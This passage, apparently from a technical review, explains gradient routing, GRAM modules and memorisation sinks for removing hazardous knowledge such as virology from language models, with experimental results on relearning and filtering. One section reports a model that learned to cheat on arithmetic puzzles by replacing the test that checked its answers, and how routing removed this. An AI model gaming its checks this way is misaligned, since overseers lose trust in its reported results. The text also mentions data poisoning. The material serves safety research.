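Switching off the reserved part on labelled retain data trains the rest of the network to work without it. Jin and colleagues do much the same in REX, by setting the new experts' router scores to minus infinity on general text. Expand, Route, Ablate does not train the network this way, which may be one reason its models wrote so badly after the deletion.

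The unlabelled category is for text that a classifier isn't sure about. In the experiments, it also contains most of the ordinary text, because the reserved part of the network needs to be switched off during training for only a fraction of the retain data.

SGTM differs from the original method mainly in what it masks. It calculates every gradient normally and then, for forget data, sets the gradients of the unreserved weights to zero before the update. In the two-neuron example, this would remove both side effects, because *w₁* and *u₁* would stay at 1 and *a* would move to 2.03 as in ordinary training, if the developer allows all text to change it.

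In a transformer, *u₁* corresponds to the weights that carry activity from MLP neurons (the MLP's second set of weights) and attention heads back to the rest of the model. The original method let forget data update these weights, so some of the capability could leak into weights that the developer would keep. It also left whole layers unmasked. Masking more layers would have made the other side effect worse, because masking an activity distorts the gradients for everything below it. SGTM can mask every layer without this distortion.

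SGTM still fits the general rule for gradient routing. It masks the links that lead out of individual weights rather than out of neurons, which amounts to giving each weight its own learning rate for each example.

### Removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia

Shilov and colleagues then tested SGTM on a realistic subject by trying to remove a model's knowledge of biology. The model had 254 million parameters and 16 layers, and they trained it on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. They labelled each article with its highest-scoring topic from Wikipedia's topic classifier, and the biology articles contained 3.7% of the tokens. They treated a random 10% of the other articles as labelled retain data and the rest as unlabelled. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons for biology.

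The researchers compared SGTM with two kinds of data filtering. The weak filter removed only the biology articles. The strict filter also removed articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment, because these contain a lot of biology that the labels miss. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so those trained on filtered data got more training on other subjects.

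Deleting part of a network can give some tokens extremely low probabilities, which would raise the loss and make the model seem to know less than it does. To avoid this, the researchers adjusted one number per token in the vocabulary after training, for both the SGTM and the filtered models. After this adjustment, SGTM had a higher biology loss than either filtering method at any given loss on other subjects. The increase was spread over many biology tokens rather than coming from a few extreme ones. The results were similar when the researchers removed military topics instead of biology.

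Losses are hard to interpret by themselves, so Shilov and colleagues converted them into compute. They trained unfiltered models of four sizes and fitted a curve of the form

loss = α · C^−β,

where *C* is the amount of computation in training. If an unfiltered model could match a given loss with 38% less compute, the penalty is 38%. A negative penalty means that the model did better than the unfiltered one.

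| Method | Penalty on related sciences | Penalty on general knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 7% | −10% |
| SGTM | 38% | 5% |
| Strict filter | 67% | −15% |

On biology, the penalty was 99% for SGTM, and 95% and 96% for the two filters. The difference is larger than it looks, because an unfiltered model would need about 1% of the compute to match the SGTM model's knowledge of biology, and 4% or 5% to match the filtered models'.

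SGTM's penalty on general knowledge is small. Shilov and colleagues report it as 5% in their results and 6% in their introduction. The penalty on related sciences is more serious. SGTM kept more knowledge of medicine and chemistry than the strict filter did, while removing more biology. But it kept considerably less medicine and chemistry than the weak filter, so a developer who wants a model to help with medical research might prefer the weak filter.

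They also tested relearning by fine-tuning all of each model's weights on equal amounts of biology and other text until its biology loss matched the unfiltered model's.

| Method | Fine-tuning steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |

RMU had mostly hidden the knowledge, whereas the SGTM model learned biology about as slowly as a model that had never read the articles.

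A generally worse model might also relearn slowly, so Shilov and colleagues repeated the test with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, at the same general-knowledge loss as the SGTM model. The SGTM model then took about as long to relearn biology as the weakly filtered model. But its biology loss fell faster at the start, and they infer that SGTM had removed some of the knowledge only superficially. The test also included only one unlearning method, RMU, with one group of settings, so a better method might narrow the gap with SGTM.

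### Choosing where, what and how hard to mask

A developer who wants to repeat this with virology has to make several choices with little theory to help. Cloud and colleagues compare the task to designing a network's architecture, which relies mostly on intuition and small trial runs.

The reserved place can be almost any part of the network, even a single number. In a model with 303 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed the token for "California" to one entry in the running total that each layer adds to. Changing that entry while the trained model generated text made it mention California in most samples. For knowledge they wanted to remove, they reserved MLP neurons, because earlier research had suggested that MLPs store facts. When they reserved attention heads instead, the deletion damaged the model's other abilities more. SGTM reserves a head in every layer without much harm,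 but it also trains the rest of the network to work without the reserved part, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

Letting forget data change some of the weights outside those meant to store the capability makes training easier, but it also lets the capability spread into them. When Shilov and colleagues let biology articles also change the second set of MLP weights and the output weights of the attention layers in the Wikipedia model, the model was better at other subjects, but the overall trade-off was worse than with SGTM or either filter. The original method of masking activities did badly because it made training harder. Its final losses, on biology and on everything else, were about what the weakly filtered model had reached a fifth of the way through training.

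The number of reserved units also matters. If there are too few, they may not have room for everything the model could learn from the forget data, and the complete model will be poor at the subject. This happened in the Wikipedia experiment, where the SGTM model had an 85% compute penalty on biology even with the reserved units switched on. That doesn't matter to a developer who only wants to remove a capability, but a vetted laboratory that received the full model trained with these settings would get one with very little knowledge of virology.

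Shilov and colleagues improved the full model by reserving 256 MLP neurons per layer instead of 64 and letting biology text change the second set of MLP weights and the embeddings, which turn tokens into numbers. With the reserved part on, the penalty on biology fell to 30%, and the model was about as good as an unfiltered one at everything else. The penalty was still 88% with the reserved part off, so removal was a little worse than with filtering, which gave a 95% penalty. They changed several settings at once, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the extra neurons.

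Labels can apply to tokens or to whole documents. Token routing can target specific words, but it routes them the same way in every context. In their virology test, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 tokens, including "DNA" and "cell", which are just as common in the biology that a developer would want to keep. An instruction for growing a virus might contain none of the 20. Document routing accounts for context, but it sends everything in a biology article to the reserved part of the network, including ordinary English that the rest could have learned from. It also leaves a paragraph about viruses unrouted if the paragraph is in an article about a city's history. Cloud and colleagues expect that some capabilities will need routing based on whole sequences, and they regard the choice of what to route as an open problem.

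When a mask weight is negative, like the −0.75 for "tree", the original neurons learn to make the word less likely while the new ones learn to make it more likely. Cloud and colleagues call this an "internal tug of war". They worried that it might account for the whole rise in forget loss, which would mean that they had only suppressed some words. In preliminary measurements, however, the loss also rose on words they had not routed, which suggests that the tug of war does not explain the whole rise. For the virology test, in a larger model, they used a mask weight so close to zero (−0.00000005) that it barely reversed learning.

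The optimiser, the part of the training program that turns gradients into updates, can also undo some of a mask's effect. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, point out that Adam, a widely used optimiser, divides each update by a running estimate of how large that weight's gradients usually are. Suppose masking cuts a weight's typical gradient from 4 to 2. The estimate falls by the same amount, so the step is 2/2 instead of 4/4, the same size as before. The mask still controls which examples influence the weight, but not how far the weight moves. Ward and colleagues fix this by basing the estimate on the gradients before masking, which halves the step to 2/4.

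Masking also needs to cover enough of the training run. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, trained six versions of the Wikipedia model, using SGTM for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training. The longer they used it, the more the model's internal activity on biology articles differed from its activity on other articles. This difference grew most between 40% and 60%.

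They then left the reserved part in place and applied three unlearning methods to each model. Under RMU and one other method, the models with at least 60% masking lost only about a quarter as much performance on other subjects as the unmasked model did, for the same increase in biology loss. With the third method, the benefit was small and within error. So even if a developer never deletes the reserved neurons, masking can reduce the damage that later unlearning does to other subjects. Masking would probably help much less if the developer added it near the end of a training run.

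### Small models and an indirect measure

All of these removal experiments used small models. The Wikipedia model is thousands of times smaller than the largest language models, and it has a simple design without mixture-of-experts layers. Biology was a fairly large part of its training data, while dangerous material would be much rarer in a typical training set. Shilov and colleagues describe the work as a proof of concept for these reasons.

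Their model was also too small to answer the questions in WMDP, so they measured only how well it predicted text, which is an indirect measure of danger. A model might predict the wording of virology papers badly and still give useful advice, or predict it well and be no help in a laboratory. By the compute measure, data filtering removed about 95% of the model's biology knowledge, which makes filtering look nearly good enough by itself. But Shilov and colleagues warn that much larger models learn more from each example and might pick up a dangerous capability from the few documents that a filter misses.

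Even if the information were completely removed from the model, someone could still paste it into a prompt, so Shilov and colleagues recommend using SGTM alongside other safeguards. Data filtering has the same weakness.

Researchers have since used gradient routing in larger models, mainly for fine-tuning. Ward and colleagues added two sets of neurons to an eight-billion-parameter model and trained it by trial and error on arithmetic puzzles. The model could also earn the reward by cheating, such as by replacing the test that checked its answer. When a monitor detected cheating, that attempt could change only one of the two added sets. With both sets on, the model cheated on up to 38% of its attempts. After the researchers deleted the set that had learned from the detected cheating, the model almost never cheated, and the share of puzzles it solved was still about 16 percentage points higher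 than before training. In a control without the routing, the model cheated on about 22% of attempts after the same deletion. Ward and colleagues report similar success with a 32-billion-parameter model that learned from recorded coding sessions.

That is strong evidence that routing can work at these sizes, but cheating on a test is a behavior the model learned in a short period of fine-tuning, not a large body of knowledge like virology. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* reports the largest tests on that kind of knowledge, using the successor to SGTM on models of up to five billion parameters. Anthropic has not tried that method at the scale of its leading models or in a production training run, and it again measured the results by text prediction rather than by performance on real tasks.

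## Building modules that can be switched off

SGTM reserves one part of the network for one subject. A developer who wants separate control over virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics needs several reserved parts, and must be able to switch off any of them without disturbing the rest. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* describes Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules (GRAM), a successor to SGTM that does this for a handful of subjects. Another design from 2026 handles millions of separate documents. Its architecture provides the places where knowledge can be stored, and the training mix determines which knowledge goes in each.

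### How GRAM trains its modules

GRAM adds one small module per sensitive subject to the core MLP in every layer. If *h* is the layer's input, *E₁* is the core MLP and *E₂* to *E_N* are the modules, the MLP output is

E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + … + m_N E_N(h),

where each *m* is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. There is no router, so the labels set the switches during training and the operator sets them afterwards.

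The table gives the rules for the main experiment. "General weights" means the core MLP and everything else the modules share, including the attention layers and the embeddings.

| Batch | Modules switched on | What learns from the batch |
|---|---|---|
| Virology | Virology | The virology module always, the general weights half the time |
| General text (80% of batches) | None | The general weights |
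| General text (20% of batches) | One at random | The general weights and that module |

Anthropic's announcement gives a simpler account, in which only the virology module learns from virology text. In practice, the developer chooses how often to freeze the general weights. Freezing them more often isolates the subject better but makes the model learn less well, which is the same trade-off as in SGTM.

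Switching on a randomly chosen module for general text lets the virology module run on ordinary text during training. Otherwise, when an operator switched it on for a vetted laboratory, its outputs would alter the model's processing of everything else in ways never tested during training.

### Compute ratio

The researchers convert losses into compute much as in the SGTM experiment, but they use a different curve. They train an ordinary model of the same size, the baseline, on all the data and fit the curve to about 100 loss measurements from that training. Another model's compute ratio on a subject is the number of steps the baseline needed to match that model's loss, divided by the number the baseline needed to reach its own final loss. A compute penalty of 38% would correspond to a ratio of about 0.62.

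Suppose the baseline's loss on virology after *s* steps is 8s^−0.1, so that it finishes at 3.18 after 10,000 steps. A second model has a virology loss of 3.41. The baseline reached that loss after

(8 / 3.41)^10 ≈ 5,000 steps,

so the second model's compute ratio is 5,000 / 10,000 = 0.5. Its loss is only 7% higher than the baseline's, because the last half of a training run lowers the loss very little. A ratio of 0.5 therefore doesn't mean that the model knows half as much virology.

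In a small model trained on children's stories, always freezing the general weights during training on the sensitive topics gave a ratio of 0.69 on topics whose modules were off and 0.90 on general stories. Never freezing them raised these ratios to 0.89 and 0.97. After a little fine-tuning on the removed topics, the never-frozen model returned to 0.97 on them, close to the baseline. Giving each topic its own module is evidently not enough if the general weights can also learn the topic.

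When the researchers never switched on a random module, the ratio on general stories was 0.98 with every module off but 0.87 with one on. At moderate settings, the ratio was about 0.93 in both cases. When they always switched one on, the general weights came to depend on a module being on, and the ratio with every module off fell to 0.79.

### Tests on children's stories

The stories came from a collection of 2 million, each with one of 48 topics. The researchers gave a module to each of four topics, including alien encounters and stories with a deadline, and treated the other 44 as general data. The model had 26 million parameters.

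They compared GRAM with data filtering and with two methods that need less compute. Data filtering took five training runs, one without any of the four topics and four that each kept one topic. One of the other two, an unlearning method called MaxEnt, trains a finished model to give every possible next token equal probability when it reads text on a topic to be removed.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adds a small correction to the weights of a finished model without changing the weights. Correcting a grid of 1,600 by 6,400 weights directly would take about 10 million numbers. LoRA might instead learn two smaller grids, one 1,600 by 128 and the other 128 by 6,400, and use their product as the correction, which takes about 1 million numbers. The researchers trained a base model on general data only, then trained a separate correction, called an adapter, for each topic. Deleting an adapter leaves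 a model that has never trained on that topic, so removal by this method is a form of filtering.

| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM matched filtering to within the variation between seeds. The ratio for filtering was 0.78, even though those models never saw the removed topics, because most of what helps to predict a story about aliens is ordinary story language. LoRA's lower scores on removed topics are less impressive because it was also worse at general stories.

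One sample shows the kind of knowledge the model loses when a module is switched off. The prompt was the start of a story in which a boy wakes to a whirring noise outside his home. The model continued with a small, glowing alien when the alien module was on, but when it was off, the boy saw tiny robots working in the fields.

DEMix, which has no shared core MLP, scored 0.25 on general stories and 0.18 on the topics kept. Each of its experts had to learn basic English again from a small share of the data.

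The researchers also raised the number of topics with modules from 4 to 20, keeping those topics' combined share of the training data at 20%. Performance on general stories and kept topics barely changed. Removal became slightly less effective, which they attributed to each module having less training data.

### Tests on virology and other dual-use subjects

The next model had 800 million parameters and trained on about 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. Four more sets, each about 40 million tokens or 0.25% of the total, covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Lisp stood in for a company's private code because it is rare compared with the other languages in the general data. The general data also included ordinary scientific papers in the same format as the sensitive ones. Without them, a module might have seemed to hold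 virology when it had mainly learned how papers format headings and citations.

Each module was a tenth as wide as the core MLP. With its module on, GRAM scored about 0.98 on virology, so a vetted laboratory would get a model about as good at predicting virology text as one trained normally. This clearly improves on the first SGTM experiment, whose full model was poor at biology. With the modules off, GRAM removed the four subjects about as well as filtering did and performed close to the baseline on general text.

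To test relearning, the researchers fine-tuned each model on about half a million tokens from each removed subject, repeating them up to 200 times and keeping the best result. This mostly reversed MaxEnt's removal, but GRAM, LoRA and filtering resisted relearning well. Half a million tokens is only 1.3% of the original training data on each subject, though, and the researchers expect that an attacker with much more data could partly restore a capability even in a filtered model.

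They also checked which words became harder to predict when a module was off. In a sentence about how the herpes virus lies dormant, the loss rose on terms like "latency" and "viral" and hardly at all on the grammar around them. They picked their example sentences as illustrations, so this is weaker evidence than the averages. Finally, they set a module's *m* to values between 0 and 1. The subject's compute ratio rose smoothly with *m* while performance on general text stayed level, so an operator could in principle grant partial access.

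### What changes in larger models

The researchers repeated the test at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, increasing the training data in proportion to model size. The results cover the configuration that keeps virology and removes the other three subjects, because that was the only filtered model they trained at every size. GRAM and LoRA gave results close to filtering at all seven sizes. The compute ratio on the removed subjects fell as the models grew, and so did the amount that fine-tuning could recover.

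The researchers suggest that a small model's progress on nuclear physics comes mostly from learning English, which a model trained without the physics papers also learns. A large model has already learned English, so more of its progress comes from the physics itself, and leaving out the physics papers sets it back further.

The ratio always compares a model with a baseline of its own size. In absolute terms, the bigger models are still better at the removed capabilities, according to the researchers' summary, also titled *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. Training the largest model took roughly 10,000 times as much computation as training the smallest, so the largest could fall well behind its own baseline and still be far better at nuclear physics than the smallest. The risk from a released model depends on what it can do, so a developer can't conclude from a falling ratio that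 larger models are safer, whether the capabilities were removed this way or by filtering.

The two largest sizes also had only one training run each, and the 5-billion-parameter GRAM model did suspiciously well on virology. The researchers trace this to a change in their training program, which saves memory by adding up gradients from several small batches before each update. In the smaller GRAM models, all the small batches in an update followed the same rule. In the largest, they could follow different rules, and the program kept each module's gradients separate. In a single test at 200 million parameters, this change alone raised GRAM's ratio on the kept subjects from 0.75 to 1.11 and left its ratio on the removed subjects at about 0.7. The smaller models had also trained on extra sensitive data to make up for the old method's weakness, and the researchers did not reduce this data for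 the largest model. GRAM's success seems to depend quite heavily on such training details.

### Where GRAM and LoRA differ

An earlier abstract of *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, which used another name for the method, said the method preserved capabilities better than LoRA. The July 2026 version found the two about equal in the main tests. LoRA is also simpler, because a developer can add adapters to a model after its general training.

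GRAM worked better than LoRA adapters when several subjects were on at once. With all four modules on, it did as well on virology as with the virology module alone, even though it had never trained with more than one module on. Adding four LoRA adapters together made the model worse at every subject. The researchers don't have a clear explanation, but the shape of the added parts isn't the cause. When they built GRAM's modules as LoRA adapters, and trained small MLPs the way they had trained the adapters, the results on single subjects depended on the training procedure, not the shape. GRAM also isolated subjects better than the adapters did when half of the labels were missing.

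Both methods avoid the repeated training runs that filtering requires. Training with GRAM took as much computation as one ordinary run, and switching on one module adds at most 10% to the active parameters in the MLP layers.

### What GRAM leaves open

Anthropic isn't sure it will ever use GRAM in its production models. For now it relies on refusal training and on classifiers that screen requests and answers, which have their own drawbacks. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut that model's biology blocks by about 85% because they stopped too many harmless requests, but still blocks dual-use work such as virology. GRAM might help researchers who have legitimate virology questions.

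Nobody yet knows whether the separation would survive the fine-tuning that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The REX results are somewhat encouraging, because removal largely survived ordinary fine-tuning. Jin and colleagues credit the router, which kept sending hazardous tokens to the hazardous experts, so most of what the model learned from those tokens was stored there. GRAM has no router, so its developer would probably have to label the fine-tuning data too.

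When Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, the team behind GRAM, posted on LessWrong, a reader asked whether any of this matters once models can work out missing knowledge or learn it from a prompt. The reply was that an attacker would have to supply a great deal of virology text, which takes computation and which a developer could detect. That seems right for a model that runs on the developer's servers, but it doesn't help with a model people can download, because nobody is watching the prompts.

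### Memorisation sinks

GRAM needs a label and a module for each sensitive subject. This is impractical for a developer who may have to remove any one of millions of documents, for example after a copyright complaint. The alternative grew out of work on memorisation. Language models tend to memorise passages that recur in their training data, but repeated text can also improve their general abilities, so deleting the repeats can make the models less capable.

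In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) first tried strict gradient masking, in which repeated stories could change only the reserved neurons and other stories could change only the remaining, general neurons. Even with every neuron on, the model performed worse than a normal one, because the general neurons learned nothing from the repeated stories. Deleting the reserved neurons made it worse still, because they had been active while the general neurons were learning, and the general neurons had come to depend on their output.

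In the first tests of the design they settled on, 70% of the MLP neurons were shared, meaning they were active on every text, and the other 30% formed a pool of "sinks". Each text's identifier selected a fixed 30% of the pool, and the remaining sinks were off for that text. All active neurons learned in the normal way, with no gradient masking. Because any given sink was usually off, the shared neurons could not come to depend on it.

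This version removed much of the memorised text, but far from all of it. With standard training, a model that saw 100 stories 128 times each memorised them almost perfectly. When the model was trained with sinks and all of them were then switched off, its loss on those stories rose to about two thirds of the loss of a model that had not memorised them. In models of 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, switching off the sinks closed at least half of the gap between repeated and new stories, without losing the general benefit of the repetition.

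### How repetition sorts facts between places

In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) used the sinks to make individual sources removable. They call the resulting models NULLs. A source can be a document, a publisher or a group of related documents. Its name seeds a random choice of sinks, so anyone who knows the name can work out which sinks belong to the source.

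Each layer of the Wikipedia model had a backbone of 500 always-active neurons and a pool of 8,000 sinks, of which each article used 100. Two articles shared only one or two sinks on average. Giving each of 6 million articles its own 100 neurons would take 600 million neurons per layer.

Suppose only one article gives the year Keldan fever was discovered, while many articles mention that viruses reproduce inside cells. Training separates the two facts as follows.

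1. The model trains on the Keldan article. The backbone and the article's sinks are both active, so both learn a little about the year.
2. The model trains on thousands of other articles. The backbone is active for all of them, and their updates gradually overwrite the year. Each of the Keldan sinks is active for only 1.25% of other articles, so the sinks keep most of what they learned.
3. The Keldan article comes round again. The sinks already help to predict the year, so the loss is small and there is little gradient left to teach it to the backbone. Any trace of it there fades.
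4. The fact about viruses keeps appearing in different articles, with different sinks each time. The backbone is active every time, so it learns the fact again before other updates can erase it. After that the loss on this fact is small whichever sinks are on, and the sinks have little reason to store it.

As a rough calculation, suppose that when a neuron is active, each text containing a fact adds 1 to its memory of that fact, and each text without the fact subtracts 0.01. The Keldan article appears five times in 1,000 texts. The backbone's total is 5 − 995 × 0.01 = −4.95, so it forgets the year faster than it learns it. The article's sinks are active for only 1.25% of the other texts, so their total is 5 − 0.0125 × 995 × 0.01 ≈ 4.9. If the fact about viruses appears in 100 texts from 100 different sources, the backbone's total is 100 − 900 × 0.01 = 91, while the sinks of any one source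 reach only about 2.

In their earlier work, Ghosal and colleagues proved bounds of this form for a repeated text in a simplified single layer. They also tracked the loss on one story that a model saw every 40 updates. With standard training, the loss swung up and down as the model kept learning and forgetting the story. With sinks, the swings were smaller and the loss stayed lower. When half of the repeated stories had inconsistent identifiers, the sinks isolated them much less well, as this explanation predicts.

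In this design, the training mix influences where knowledge is stored. The backbone is always active, while each sink is rarely active, and the number of sources that repeat a fact determines which kind of module stores it. But if 50 websites copied the Keldan article and the developer counted each copy as a separate source, the year would tend to move into the backbone, and switching off the original article's sinks would no longer remove it.

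### Removing one article from Wikipedia

Ghosal and colleagues trained a model with 1 billion parameters on seven passes through about 6 million Wikipedia articles. They turned sentences from the articles into fill-in-the-blank questions and divided the probability of the right answer by the average probability of several plausible wrong ones. They counted a fact as known if this truth ratio was above 1.

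To remove an article, they switched off its sinks and used those of the most similar other article. The model's truth ratios hardly changed on facts that also appeared elsewhere, but fell close to zero on most facts found only in the removed article. The model could still answer questions about a few of those facts, but so could a model retrained without the article, presumably by inferring the answers from related material. Two post-hoc unlearning methods did much worse, damaging facts from similar articles about as fast as they removed the target.

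The sinks did not make the model worse in general. It averaged 56.0% on four standard benchmarks, compared with 55.5% for an ordinary model of the same size. In smaller tests, giving each article more sinks helped the model remember more without making the article harder to remove. When articles shared more of their sinks, the model remembered less and slightly more knowledge leaked into the backbone.

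### Removing Harry Potter

The second test used a larger source, the seven Harry Potter books. Ghosal and colleagues grouped a collection of web pages into 5,000 clusters by topic, added the books as one more source, and trained another model with 1 billion parameters. With the books' sinks off, the model predicted the text of the books and answered questions about them no better than a model trained without the books. When it was given the opening words of the first book, its continuation turned to a city council's business.

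When attacked, it also behaved like the model trained without the books. An automated search for prompts that would make the models reproduce passages worked no better on one than on the other. When the researchers fine-tuned both models on part of the books, the two learned at about the same rate. By contrast, fine-tuning undid the effects of a post-hoc unlearning method within 10 steps.

These results depend on the sinks staying off. When the model runs, the program compares the prompt with every source and switches on the sinks of the closest one, so the operator can remove a source by taking it off the list. The knowledge is still in the weights, and someone who downloaded the model could switch the sinks back on using the source's name. The developer can remove the source permanently by setting the weights of its sinks to zero, but other sources also use those neurons. Erasing one Wikipedia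 article this way removes about 1.25% of every other article's sinks, which is probably harmless, but erasing 100 articles would destroy about 72% of the pool.

### Choosing between the two designs

GRAM suits a developer who wants to control a few broad subjects. Each subject has its own neurons, so the developer can delete one module before releasing a model without changing the others, and an operator can run several modules together. NULLs suit a developer who may need to remove any of millions of sources while keeping what the model also learned from other sources. They are less suited to questions that draw on several sources, because the program switches on only one source's sinks at a time. Ghosal and colleagues leave that problem to later work.

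For virology, keeping knowledge that other sources also teach would be a serious drawback if every paper were its own source. Thousands of papers repeat the field's central facts, so the backbone would learn those facts and keep them even after every paper's sinks were switched off. The developer would have to treat all of virology as a single source, as the researchers did with the Harry Potter books. As with GRAM, the developer would then need to know which documents are about virology, and would have to decide this before training begins.

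## Working with missing and wrong labels

Gradient routing needs labels, and anyone who can label virology text could instead delete it from the training data. If the labels were perfect, a developer who only wanted a model without virology would have little reason to do more. But real labels contain mistakes. When a filter misses a virology document, the whole network learns from it as if it were ordinary text, whereas with routing, much of what the document teaches may still end up in the reserved part of the network.

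### What a real filter gets wrong

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and removed text related to biological threats from the training data of some of them. Their filter first flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178, such as "filoviruses" and "viral assembly". A language model had extracted these terms from papers on the subject.

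A filter's recall is the share of target documents it flags, and its precision is the share of flagged documents that are targets. In the harder of two tests, the keyword list had a recall of 98% and a precision of 44%. The test set had about 10,800 target documents and 19,500 others, so the list caught about 10,600 targets, missed about 200, and wrongly flagged about 13,500 harmless documents. These figures describe the keyword list alone, although Shilov and colleagues quote them as the accuracy of a classifier. The test was harder than filtering ordinary web text because many of the harmless documents were biology papers or web pages that the list had already flagged.

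To reduce the false alarms, O'Brien and colleagues used a small classifier to review the flagged documents and returned the harmless ones to the training data. The amount removed depended heavily on the classifier's threshold. In the last phase of training, which used more curated text, the keyword list alone removed 9.4% of documents. Adding the classifier lowered this to 5.0% when it rejected any document it rated at least 1% likely to be a target, and to 2.0% when the threshold was 50%. No setting is obviously correct, because many documents are useful for both harmless and harmful purposes.

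The classifier's training labels were also imperfect. Nearly all the expert-labelled documents were scientific papers, but the same knowledge can appear in a lecture, a news story or an exam. The researchers tried to cover these by having a language model rewrite papers in other styles and label a sample of web pages.

Despite these problems, the filter worked well. It lowered accuracy from 43% to about 35% on multiple-choice questions about the target subject, selected to be hard to guess from the options alone. When the models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, accuracy fell from 36% to about 24%, roughly chance. Average scores on general benchmarks hardly changed, and filtering added less than 1% to training compute.

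The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the removed kind of text, over ten times as much as the post-hoc methods could. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid those methods but had no effect on the filtered models. But the filtered models could still answer questions when O'Brien and colleagues put the relevant passage in the prompt.

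The filter worked well despite being so imprecise, partly because the researchers chose to remove too much text rather than too little. They warn that losing so much text may affect a model in ways that standard benchmarks don't detect. For a developer who wants a model to know cell biology, the 13,500 false alarms may matter more than the 200 misses.

Shilov and colleagues worry more about the misses. They cite research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in the training data. This research found that the number of documents needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models grow. If this is also true of ordinary knowledge, larger models will need more accurate filters, because a filter that misses 2% of the target documents lets more of them through as the training set grows. But planting a single behaviour is much simpler than teaching virology, so the comparison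 may not hold.

### How absorption works

Cloud and colleagues proposed absorption to explain why routing seemed to work even on text they had not labelled. It has three steps.

1. Labelled virology text trains the reserved neurons, which learn features that are useful for virology in general.
2. When the model trains on unlabelled virology text, the reserved neurons are still switched on, so they help with the prediction.
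3. This leaves a smaller error, so the other neurons have less reason to learn the same features.

Suppose the right prediction needs a total contribution of 2 from virology features, and the loss is half the squared error. If the reserved neurons contribute nothing, the error is 2. If they already contribute 1.8, the error is 0.2, so the gradient reaching the ordinary neurons is a tenth as large. The unlabelled text can also train the reserved neurons, which reduces the error further. The memorisation sinks of Ghosal and colleagues depend on a similar effect.

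In *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*, Nardo (2025) describes the reserved neurons as "a path of least resistance". A capable model will learn dangerous facts from supposedly safe text if they help it predict that text. A filtered model has to store those facts in its general weights, but in a routed model the reserved neurons can already supply them, so there is no pressure to store a second copy.

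A commenter on the essay doubted this because gradients from unlabelled text pass back through the reserved neurons to earlier layers, which might then learn the knowledge themselves. The commenter estimated a roughly 63% chance that a routed network would still learn significantly more of the unwanted behaviour than a filtered one, and suggested blocking the gradient behind the reserved neurons. The concern is reasonable because even SGTM, which masks every layer for labelled forget data, lets unlabelled text change the whole network.

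### Routing one word, then twenty

Two of Cloud and colleagues' experiments test whether a narrow label can capture a broader subject. In the first, they routed only "California" to a single entry in the model's running total, then checked which tokens' output weights were most closely aligned with that entry. "California" ranked first, followed by variants of the word and then Oregon, Colorado, Texas, Florida, Arizona and Sacramento. The top 300 also included "Yosemite", "Schwarzenegger" and "almonds", but also less obvious words such as "villain" and "timeout".

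The researchers had not routed any of these other words, so the entry represented something broader than its label, but this is only weak evidence for the third step of absorption. A language model normally gives related words similar output weights, so fixing the direction for "California" might also shift the weights for the other states toward that direction. The researchers tested the entry by increasing its effect rather than deleting it, so the rest of the network may also have represented California.

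The second experiment did include a deletion. Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 0.7 billion parameters on educational web pages and some virology papers. They routed the 20 virology tokens to 80 MLP neurons in each of the first eight layers. They then deleted those neurons, trained the model briefly on general text to repair the damage, and tested relearning on two virology documents.

| Validation text | Rise in loss after deletion | Rise after repair and relearning |
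|---|---|---|
| Virology papers | 1.687 | 0.182 |
| Virology papers, without the 20 tokens | 1.638 | 0.171 |
| General web text | 1.939 | 0.032 |

A rise of 0.182 means that the model gives the correct next token about 17% less probability on average, compared with about 3% less for a rise of 0.032. The difference remained when the researchers left the 20 routed tokens out of the calculation, so the deletion also made the model worse at predicting other tokens. This supports absorption better than the California experiment does.

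But immediately after the deletion, performance had dropped more on general text than on virology. Virology showed the larger drop only after the repair, which used general text and so would naturally help general text most. Two documents are also a very weak relearning test. The experiment had no filtered model for comparison, so it can't show how much virology knowledge was left.

### Hiding some of the labels

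A more controlled way to test absorption is to start with correct labels and hide some of them. Cloud and colleagues did this in their experiment on removing stories about forests. They treated every story with a hidden label as retain data, both for routing and for the methods they compared it with.

Expand, Route, Ablate did better than every other method whenever some labels were missing, both before and after retraining on 64 forest stories. By Nardo's approximate figures, when half of the forest stories had labels, the method raised the loss on forest stories by about 0.5 and filtering raised it by about 0.3. When only a quarter had labels, the increases were about 0.25 and 0.15. Filtering did badly because the model could still learn from the forest stories the filter missed, which numbered about 40,000 of the 80,000 in the training set when half had labels.

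The model's performance on other stories got worse as the researchers routed more text, so some of the rise in loss on forest stories may come from general damage to the model.

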